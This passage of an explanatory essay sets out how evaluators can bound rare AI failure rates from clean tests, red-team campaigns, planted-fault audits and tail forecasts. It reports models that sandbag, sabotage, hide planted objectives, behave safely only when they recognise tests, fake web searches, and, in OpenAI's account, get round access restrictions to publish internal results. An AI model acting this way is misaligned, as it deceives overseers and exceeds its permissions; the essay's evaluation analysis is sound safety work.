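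If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere among its B attempts. With p = 8.8%, its chance of getting them is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. In 169 attempts, the number that was acceptable with a full reset, the chance is more than 99.9%.

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. Suppose an agent may make a million attempts and the evaluator wants its chance of completing the task to be at most 1 in 10,000. At the same confidence, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that the evaluator needs about 1,200 clean tests with a full reset and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. With one checkpoint halfway through the four milestones, their formula gives about 31,000. A real agent that has rented a server or saved a stolen password still has it when a later step goes wrong, so for many tasks the full-reset figure would be far too low.

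### When the milestone calculation applies

The calculation assumes that the agent must pass the milestones in order, with no shortcut or alternative route, and that every attempt counts towards the limit. It also assumes that the agent's chance of success at each milestone in deployment is never higher than the chance measured in the tests, whatever has happened earlier.

The last condition is much stronger than requiring the average success rates to match. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed in the 1 in 100 campaigns where some hidden circumstance is present, such as an especially capable user guiding the agent. In all other campaigns, both steps would fail. Testing each step in new campaigns would show a 1% success rate per step, and multiplying those rates would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing the task. But the agent would complete it in 1 in 100 campaigns, because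 whenever the first step succeeds, the second does too.

If such dependence can take any form, dividing the task into milestones doesn't help. Forty clean tests then support a bound of only about 9% on a single run through the task, about the same as forty clean attempts at the whole task would. The improvement from 9% to 1 in 16,600 comes from the assumption about dependence.

Above all, the prepared states must represent those the agent would reach in deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and acknowledge that the tests don't check it. An evaluator might give the agent a tidy folder and a correct summary of its progress, whereas an agent that reached that point by itself would have its own notes, tools and mistakes. These differences could make the next step harder or easier. The paper cites a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, who found that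 estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

The four-milestone record comes from a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on a task called "Implement paper". Both models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues used independent uniform priors for the milestones and reported an upper credible bound below 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete trial succeeds, but they made no claim about repeated attempts. The reanalysis applies the limits of 169, 185 and 10 attempts to this record, if all the assumptions hold. It also gives a limit of 166 complete trials with a full reset, nearly the same as the number of attempts because most trials would end at the first milestone.

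The 1 in 2,700 figure is a Bayesian bound on a single trial, so these results don't contradict it. But they show that we can infer little from that bound about an agent that can keep trying and save its progress.

### Conversations with many turns

A model can fail at any turn of a conversation. If every turn is safe with probability at least 99%, whatever came before, the probability that all 20 turns of a conversation are safe is at least 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For 100 turns, this lower bound falls to about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this exponential decline by grouping similar conversation states and calculating separate bounds for turns within a group and moves between groups. In experiments on six language models, measured safety was higher than the certified bounds.

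Evaluators can avoid multiplying the turns by treating a whole conversation as one test. *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, does this with a framework called C3LLM. According to a summary of the same name by some of the researchers, the framework links related prompts in a graph and generates conversations from it. The simplest version picks prompts independently, a second follows connected paths, and a third adapts its path to steer the model towards a harmful answer. An AI judge labels the responses, and the researchers calculate exact confidence bounds on the probability of a catastrophic one. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound exceeded 70% in one set of cybercrime conversations.

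A high lower bound on the failure rate is fairly easy to establish because failures are plentiful. Showing that a model is very safe takes many more conversations. If none of n sampled conversations produced a catastrophic response, the same method would give an upper bound of about 3.7/n at 95% confidence. This is slightly above the rule of three's 3/n because the method splits the permitted error between the upper and lower bounds. An upper bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 37,000 conversations with no catastrophic response, and it would apply only to conversations drawn from the graph in the same way.

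## Is a deliberate search worth more than a random sample?

The 1/n limit assumes that the tests are a random sample of the uses the claim is about. A red team instead picks the inputs it thinks most likely to cause a failure, such as web pages with hidden instructions, so the AI should fail much more often in these tests than in ordinary use. If even this search finds no failures, the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower still.

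To make the argument precise, let Q be the distribution of the red team's test inputs and P the distribution of real uses. Suppose every input that can make the system fail is at least λ times as likely under Q as under P. Adding up over all those inputs, the failure rate under Q is at least λ times the rate under P, so

failure rate in deployment ≤ failure rate under Q / λ

A thousand independent clean tests give a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate under Q. If λ = 1,000, dividing by λ gives a bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 334,000, on the deployment rate. Random sampling would need about a million clean tests to reach the same bound.

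Anthropic's browser test shows how λ could be this large. Every test session contained an attack. If only one real session in 1,000 contained an attack, and real attackers used the same mix of attacks as the testers, λ would be 1,000. The cautious bound for Claude Opus 5 of 2.3% per attacked session would then become 23 in a million across all sessions.

### λ must hold for the failures nobody found

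Because the probabilities under Q add up to 1, the inputs that a red team makes at least 1,000 times as likely can account for at most a thousandth of real use. Someone who claims that λ is 1,000 is claiming that all the failures lie within that thousandth and that the red team knew where to find them.

Suppose the red team writes all its prompts in English, but 1% of the system's traffic is in Welsh and the system fails in 1% of those conversations. The deployment failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times the bound, yet all 1,000 English tests can pass. For the Welsh failures λ is zero, so the clean run puts no limit on how often they occur.

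The red team can check λ against failures it already knows about, but that check is biased because a search mostly finds the kinds of failure that it makes more likely. Failures found in other ways, such as through user complaints, are a fairer test, though they still leave out failures that nobody has noticed.

In 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, but the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August, while preparing transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

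The success of a deliberate search can also depend mostly on knowing where to look. In the auditing games of *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team tried to identify a model that another team had compromised. For language models, the effective methods needed some hints about the kind of input on which the compromised model misbehaved.

A red team can insure itself by drawing half of its tests from ordinary traffic. If 500 random tests and 500 targeted ones all pass, the random half gives a bound of 0.6% on the deployment rate even if the targeted half looked in entirely the wrong places. If λ really is 1,000 for the targeted half, the bound is about 6 in a million, only twice as high as with 1,000 targeted tests. (Importance sampling, a way of estimating rare failure rates, uses the same ratio between Q and P.)

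### How often the search finds harm in safe and unsafe models

Kaur has a second way of valuing a search, which uses two probabilities instead of λ: q₁, the chance that the procedure finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. Both depend on the procedure as well as the model. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that testers must first define by stating the attackers' goals, their resources and what counts as success.

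If n independent runs of the procedure find nothing, they multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. This is the earlier formula for two candidate rates, with q₁ and q₀ replacing those rates. Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds.

| Procedure | Trials | q₁ | q₀ | Evidence from a clean result | Odds of "unsafe" divided by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
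| Fixed list of prompts | 520 prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.38 bits | 1.3 |
| Campaign that separates the two well | 1 campaign | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| Campaign that separates them poorly | 5 campaigns | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 |

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula, and none was measured. With rates like those in the second row, one clean campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list with the rates in the first row. Three clean campaigns would satisfy the regulator who wanted the odds to fall a hundredfold.

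In the third row, the procedure nearly always finds harm, but it does so in acceptable models almost as often as in unsafe ones. A clean campaign therefore provides only 0.58 bits of evidence, compared with 3.17 in the second row, and five clean campaigns provide slightly less evidence than a single one in the second row. These figures don't support Kaur's claim that the two rows differ by two orders of magnitude.

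Five clean campaigns in the third row would also be very unlikely, with a chance of 1 in 100,000 if the model is unsafe and about 1 in 13,000 if it is acceptable. An assessor who saw this result should first check whether the attacks reached the model.

This approach can avoid the 1/n limit because q₁ needn't depend on how often a fault causes failures in deployment. Suppose a model has a hidden trigger that users would hit once in ten million conversations. If a skilled red team would find such a trigger 90% of the time, failing to find one is strong evidence that it isn't there.

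But q₁ has to be right for whatever fault the model might have, and λ presents the same difficulty. Suppose a procedure never raises a false alarm and finds 90% of faults with probability 0.9 per campaign, but can't find the other 10%. An unsafe model then has a 19% chance of passing one campaign and a 10.1% chance of passing three. That chance never falls below 10%, however many campaigns the team runs, so an assessor who began at even odds could never become more than 91% confident that the model is acceptable.

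### A hundred probes, one trial

Kaur counts a hundred probes as one trial when an expert chooses each probe after reading the reply to the last, because the probes aren't independent. If the expert starts with a bad idea, the next 99 probes may be variations on it. A longer campaign is more likely to find a fault, but q₁ already includes that effect. Counting the probes again as 100 trials would turn 3.17 bits into 317. Kaur considers this the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the formula in their own favour.

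A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first. Two operators who work from the same list of known jailbreaks are probably not independent.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team as a process for producing inputs, one that may have a small chance of success even if it usually finds nothing. The 1/n limit then applies to that chance, where n is the number of campaigns. At 95% confidence, one clean campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that the next one succeeds, and ten clean campaigns give a bound of 26%.

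Suppose each campaign has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a failure. A red team that runs ten will find nothing about 90% of the time. If a thousand equally skilled outsiders each run one after release, at least one will almost certainly find a failure. The Alignment Research Center points out that users can also put more resources into the search than the red team did.

### Testing the search on a known fault

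Evaluators can estimate q₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the fault. They run the full procedure against this model many times and record the fraction of runs that find the fault. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost no laboratories report this rate.

If ten out of ten campaigns find the fault, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 74%. Raising the bound to 90% takes 29 successes out of 29.

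In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI investigator finds planted faults. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it further not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The researchers tested the agent with 13 sets of tools, running it 16 times on each model with each set.

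The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied passages of plain text, which the target then continued outside its usual chat format. On the group of models hardest to audit, success averaged 22.2% across tools.

These rates make an unsuccessful search fairly weak evidence. Even if the agent never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would provide 1.25 bits of evidence at a success rate of 58.0% and 0.36 bits at 22.2%. The lower figure is about the same as the figure for the 520 fixed prompts in the table.

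The averages also combine faults that are easy to find with others that the agent nearly always missed. Using chat alone, the agent identified the models that withhold information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, five runs would have a 28% chance of finding it. With the best tool, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs. A red team that has already tried one method may therefore learn more from a different one than from repeating the first.

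Sheshadri and colleagues report that Anthropic had four teams of human researchers play the same game, investigating a model with a hidden objective, and that three of the teams found the objective.

### False alarms

*AuditBench* can't provide q₀, because every model in it has a planted fault and the agent always has to submit ten guesses. In a real audit, the agent would also have to decide whether anything was wrong. Measuring q₀ requires models without the fault, and Kaur considers q₀ the harder of the two rates to estimate. If evaluators can only put an upper limit on q₀, they can use that limit in the formula, though the result will then understate the evidence.

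In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

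The automated auditor's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but the system lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. So q₁ has to include both the chance that the search produces a failure and the chance that somebody notices it.

A procedure that flagged safe and unsafe models equally often would get all five right at most 3.5% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the audit can tell the two kinds apart. But five models are too few to measure how well it does so. With a separate 95% bound on each rate, we can conclude only that q₁ is at least 37% and q₀ is at most 78%.

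The study also supports the basic case for deliberate search. In a separate test on ordinary users' coding work, some models committed blatant sabotage in less than 1% of their responses, but the audit still found sabotage by these models.

False alarms were a problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. In each game, one team prepared five models, some of which might be sandbagging, and another team had to identify every sandbagger without accusing a benign model. One approach is to try to draw out a model's hidden ability, for instance with extra training, and see whether its scores rise. But the paper reports that benign models' scores sometimes rose too, so higher scores were an unreliable sign of sandbagging.

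### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

A planted fault may be easier to find than an accidental one. Developers usually plant faults by training the model further on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this training changes a small and readable part of the model's internal representations, and they caution that a fault that emerged more diffusely might be harder to detect. If so, the q₁ they measured is too high for accidental faults.

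Planting a fault can also damage the model in ways that make it harder to audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models trained to make a yes-or-no decision by a hidden rule. One had learned to answer in a single word, so it gave no explanation when asked for one, and auditors had less success finding its rule. A model that acquired the same rule naturally would probably still be able to hold a conversation.

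In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers used several training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. How well they could detect the same quirk from a model's internals depended strongly on the training method.

The evidence suggests that artificial faults aren't always easier to find by about the same amount, so evaluators probably can't correct for the difference with a single adjustment to q₁. Wang and colleagues audited 163 medical models with planted biases about patients' race, gender or age. Among the models with a racial bias, those that had kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias. Among those with a gender bias, the models that had kept more of their chat quality revealed less. These are correlations, so they don't establish that the loss of accuracy or chat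 quality changed the results.

Some controls don't need a planted fault. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) mentions a proposal to use censored language models, which withhold things they know. Older models with known weaknesses are another option. Anthropic's browser attacks often succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so the testers' methods work on a vulnerable system. But we can't infer from this how often those methods would find a subtle gap in Opus 5's safeguards.

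An assessor can use several controls with different faults and base the calculation on the lowest q₁. This is more cautious than using the average, but the real fault could still be harder to find than any of the controls. Kaur adds that q₁ will also be too high if the model under test detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

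## What if the system behaves differently in deployment?

A clean run bounds the failure rate under the test distribution Q, but developers want to know the rate under the deployment distribution P. Suppose an assistant fails whenever a conversation runs past 50 turns. Each test has a one-in-a-million chance of running that long, but a fifth of real conversations do. The assistant has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 independent tests, yet it will fail in one out of five real conversations.

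Kaur makes the general argument that however many tests the system passes under Q, its failure rate under P could still be almost anything. If all the failures lie in some region A of the possible inputs, the probability of A can be as close to 0 as we like under Q and as close to 1 as we like under P. To put a limit on the failure rate under P, an assessor needs a transfer assumption, which is a stated reason why the rate under Q limits the rate under P. The factor λ for deliberate searches was one such assumption.

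An assessor could also assume that Q and P are nearly the same. Their failure rates can then differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that Q and P give to any one set of inputs. An input here must include everything the system can see, such as file names and the tools it has. To support a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 this way, the distance must be below 1 in 10,000. At that distance, even the best possible guesser, shown an input that is equally likely to be a test or a real use, would be right no more than 50.005% of the time.

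### Two failure rates in the prior

A Bayesian assessor now needs a prior over two failure rates, θ under Q and θ under P. If the prior treats them as independent, the joint density is the product of a density for each. A clean run of n tests multiplies this product by (1 − θ)ⁿ, where θ is the test rate. The deployment rate doesn't appear in that factor, so even a million clean tests would leave the assessor's belief about it unchanged.

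Complete independence is too pessimistic for most systems, since the same model runs in both settings. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the test and deployment failure rates are equal and a 10% chance that they are unrelated, with a flat prior on each rate. A clean run is equally likely whether the rates are equal or unrelated, so the 90% doesn't change. After 10,000 clean tests, the assessor is 95% confident that the test rate is at most 3 in 10,000, but only 85.5% confident that the deployment rate is within that limit (0.9 × 95%, plus a negligible amount). More clean tests can raise the assessor's confidence about the deployment rate to about 90% at most.

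### A model that is safe only when tested

Suppose an assessor considers three hypotheses about a model. It may be reliably safe, never failing in testing or deployment. It may be ordinary, with a failure rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Or it may be safe only when tested.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of 10,000 clean tests | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliably safe | 0.60 | 1 | 85.7% |
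| Ordinary model | 0.30 | 1 in 10,001 | 0.004% |
| Safe only when tested | 0.10 | 1 | 14.3% |

The tests almost rule out the ordinary model, and the other two hypotheses share its 30% probability in proportion to their priors. The probability that the model is safe only when tested therefore rises from 10% to about 14%, even though it passed every test. "Reliably safe" remains six times as probable as "safe only when tested", because a clean run was certain under both hypotheses. The first ten clean tests raise the probability of "safe only when tested" to 13.8%, and the other 9,990 add half a percentage point.

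The tests were still well worth running. If a model that is safe only when tested fails in 1% of real uses, the clean tests lower the average deployment failure rate across the three hypotheses from 15.1% to 0.14%, or about 1 in 700. But nearly all of the remaining 0.14% comes from the third hypothesis, and further clean tests can't reduce that part.

The example also favors the reliably safe model by assuming that it never fails. If it fails once in 10,000 uses in both settings, it has only a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. A clean run then lowers the ratio from six to one to 2.2 to one, so passing every test makes the model look less safe.

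To raise the ratio, an assessor needs evidence that is more likely if the model is reliably safe, which monitored real use can provide. A model that fails in 1% of real uses has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 without failing, so 300 failure-free uses would raise the ratio to about 122 to one and cut the 14% to 0.8%. Tests that the model can't distinguish from real use would do the same, and evidence from the model's internals might also help. But if the model fails in only one in a million real uses, 300 failure-free uses provide hardly any evidence, because the 1/n limit applies to real use too.

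### Normative indistinguishability

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a formal version of the problem. In the paper, a hypothesis is a complete account of how a model would behave in every possible interaction. The theorem assumes that:

- the evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions
- the hypotheses include some on which the model's behaviour depends on cues that go with being in a test
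- at least two hypotheses agree on every interaction in the tests and differ somewhere outside them.

Those two hypotheses then give every possible test record the same probability, so no method of scoring the record can tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability. The likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the first and third rows of the table.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that an indistinguishable pair of models exists. This assumption is fair if the question is whether to rule such models out, because giving them zero prior probability would assume the conclusion, just as ruling out high failure rates in advance would.

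The model doesn't need any intentions to behave this way. Santos-Grueiro simulates agents crossing a grid that contains lava. Every test layout has visible guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. A careful agent always steers away from the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed nine times and the other eight. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

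An assessor can't tell from the premise how probable such a model is, however. Training might favour simple rules, which would make such a model less likely, because two modes of behaviour seem more complicated than one. In response to this argument, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a label meaning "refuse" when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and "comply" when they mentioned deployment. It chose the right label every time on new prompts.

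This shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a model. But the examples spelled out the rule, so the experiment doesn't show how often training for some other purpose would produce one. It justifies a prior probability above zero, but the 10% in the table would need further evidence.

The trained rule was also sensitive to wording. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions in 2,880 cases, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of them and no valid label in two thirds. Santos-Grueiro interprets the drop as the model selecting a different policy about 84% of the time. That is too strong, because under the reworded evaluation instructions the model never gave the deployment label and mostly gave output in the wrong format.

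This fragility helps testers. The theorem assumes that the two hypotheses predict the same result on every test, but a real model that is safe only when tested has to recognise the tests, and its fault could show in any test it fails to recognise.

Santos-Grueiro also proves that behaviour in the two settings can't differ by more than √(2I), where I is the information (in nats) that the model's context carries about which setting it is in. If the context carries no such information, behaviour can't differ. But guaranteeing a difference of at most 1 in 10,000 requires I to be no more than five billionths of a nat, whereas perfect recognition corresponds to 0.69 nats. In a follow-up, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trains models to make this information harder to extract from their internal representations. The training reduced failures that depended on the setting,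 but Santos-Grueiro concludes that it can't guarantee their removal.

### How well do models recognise tests?

Today's models recognise many tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live service. The researchers chose each model's questions separately to bring out its ability as well as possible.

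The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more like an evaluation than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Li and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

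These scores depend partly on which model wrote the transcript. That factor explained 11% of the variation in ratings, and every judge rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Li and colleagues also assume, without testing this, that the models answered honestly.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference with OpenAI's own tests and traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether complete records of its own behaviour came from evaluations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of each kind of traditional evaluation as an evaluation, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Most of its judgements seemed to depend on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

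If a model can recognise 98.9% of 10,000 failure-free tests as tests, and behaves well whenever it does, only the other 110 are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 2.7% on the failure rate in real use, instead of 0.03%. Even this bound assumes that the 110 tests are a fair sample of real uses.

Williams and colleagues used an automated monitor to measure how often GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly stated, without the model being asked, that it was in a safety evaluation. This happened in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, which found such reasoning in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in some tests. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate rose from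 20% to 80% during training. These rates are lower limits on how often the models recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

Evidence that a model recognises tests doesn't show that it behaves differently in them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares open models on how well they detect tests, how much their behaviour changes and how easily researchers can control it. Only one of 15 correlations between these measures was statistically significant. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being in a test and its safety-related behaviour changed. A model might also behave worse in a test than in deployment because it infers that its actions have no real consequences, and the test would then overstate the failure rate.

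*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in an evaluation too often for the results to be reliable.

### A gap that needed no recognition

A system can also fail in use because the tests left out the conditions that cause the failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work unsupervised for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one case, it got around restrictions on its outside access and published results it was told to share only within the company. It kept trying for about an hour before it succeeded, whereas earlier models had given up.

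OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions as well as single actions. It then restored limited access. When it published the report several weeks later, in July 2026, it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access.

OpenAI points to evaluations designed for shorter tasks, and nothing in the report suggests that the model had behaved well earlier because it recognised the tests. A failure that appears only after an hour of work has no chance of appearing in ten-minute tests, however many are run. The report doesn't give the number of earlier tests or internal sessions, so we can't tell how far apart the two failure rates were, but it does show that the failure region in Kaur's argument is a practical problem.

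### Benchmark prompts and real queries

Kaur tried to measure the difference between Q and P by comparing prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure compared the words in the prompts, and the other compared numerical representations of their meaning. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (0.057 and 0.055).

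Kaur concludes that the benchmarks cover a narrow range of possible attacks and partly duplicate each other. The duplication is doubtful, because on two other measures AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

Kaur acknowledges a more important limit. The real queries are a sample of ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate attackers. A good set of attacks should look unlike ordinary use, but it might still closely resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

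Similarity scores couldn't serve as a transfer assumption for rare failures anyway, because they are averages, and a kind of use that makes up 1 in 10,000 queries barely affects them. A sample of 9,089 queries also has about a 40% chance of containing no examples of that use.

### How far realistic tests close the gap

One reply is that developers can make Q much more like P. Williams and colleagues do this with records of real conversations. They remove identifying details, keep each conversation up to some message from the user, and let the new model write the next response. Automated graders count the bad responses to forecast how often they will occur after release, and OpenAI then compares the forecast with what happens. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

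This removes most of the cues. On all three of the study's measures of test recognition, the simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. For coding agents, the simulation also had to imitate the tools and files an agent would encounter. Another model was given pairs of records and asked to pick the real one. With every improvement in place, it chose the simulated record 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Without those improvements, it chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time.

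Tests that a model writes from scratch need more improvement to look realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the improved tests consistently looked more realistic than those of Petri, Anthropic's open auditing tool, but in some settings they still seldom looked more realistic than the real record of the same task.

The forecasts from simulated conversations were useful but imprecise. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

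The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce.

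Based on this record, an assessor could adopt the transfer assumption that the real rate is never more than 21 times the simulated one. A million clean simulated conversations would then give an upper bound of about 63 in a million, or 1 in 16,000, instead of 3 in a million. But the factor of 21 comes from kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew how to count, and the real and simulated rates of a failure nobody has seen could differ by more.

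The method also has limitations that a larger sample won't fix. The main study excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and programs that call the model directly. It regenerates one response at a time, so it may miss failures that build up over a long session. New tools can cause failures that old conversations would never provoke. Williams and colleagues also note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear among a million simulated ones, even if the simulation matches deployment perfectly.

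Outside assessors have a harder task because they lack the private records. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. That may be accurate enough to compare common faults in two models, but the test covered only OpenAI's chat traffic.

Data from actual use avoid the need to match Q to P, because each monitored use is already a draw from P. If 10,000 randomly chosen real uses are independent and a reliable monitor finds no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate in real use is again about 3 in 10,000. With this approach, however, some failures will reach real users before anyone can fix them, which is why OpenAI started with limited internal access. The bound also holds only while the pattern of use stays the same. If the developer gives the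 model a new tool or opens it to a new group of customers, those 10,000 uses no longer represent how the model will be used.

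## Can rare failure rates be measured without waiting for a failure?

A clean run records that the model passed every test, but not how likely it was to fail each one. A model may refuse two prompts when it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying with the first and a 1 in a trillion chance of complying with the second. A developer with full access to the model can measure that difference. The developer can also alter the model to make failures common, study its internal calculations, or prove that some inputs are safe. These methods can estimate failure rates far below 1/n, but each relies on an assumption instead of observed failures.

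### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of tests to forecast how likely the riskiest queries in a much larger deployment are to produce an unwanted behaviour. They start with each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled response shows the behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific output, the tester can calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in that output. Otherwise, the tester estimates p by sampling many responses to the same query and counting how many show the behaviour.

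The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test set and estimate what fraction of all queries would score at least as high. With 1,000 tests, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction, plotted against the score.
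4. Extend the line to a fraction of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n deployment queries, then convert that score back into a probability.

On such a line, the exponent of p shrinks by the same proportion every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is 2.67 for 10,000 queries, 1.78 for 100,000 and 1.19 for a million. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then have about a 1 in 60 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in a million about 1 in 15. A tester who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

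To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. The forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the true value 72% of the time.

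The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given p were better, typically off by a factor of six or seven even when no test query had exceeded that p.

Estimating the failure rate without observing a failure requires assuming that the line stays straight beyond the tests and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, so the experiments don't show whether the line stays straight up to billions of queries.

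### When the tests lack a kind of query

Suppose 1 in 100,000 queries belongs to an unusual kind that the model handles badly. A deployment of a million queries would contain about ten of these, but a set of 1,000 tests has a 99% chance of containing none. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them carries no information about the unusual kind.

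*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into three main parts. Random variation in the top test scores usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes the tail is a straight line, so curvature in the true tail can make the forecast too high or too low. Leaving a rare, risky kind of query out of the tests always lowers the forecast.

The forecast also failed on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

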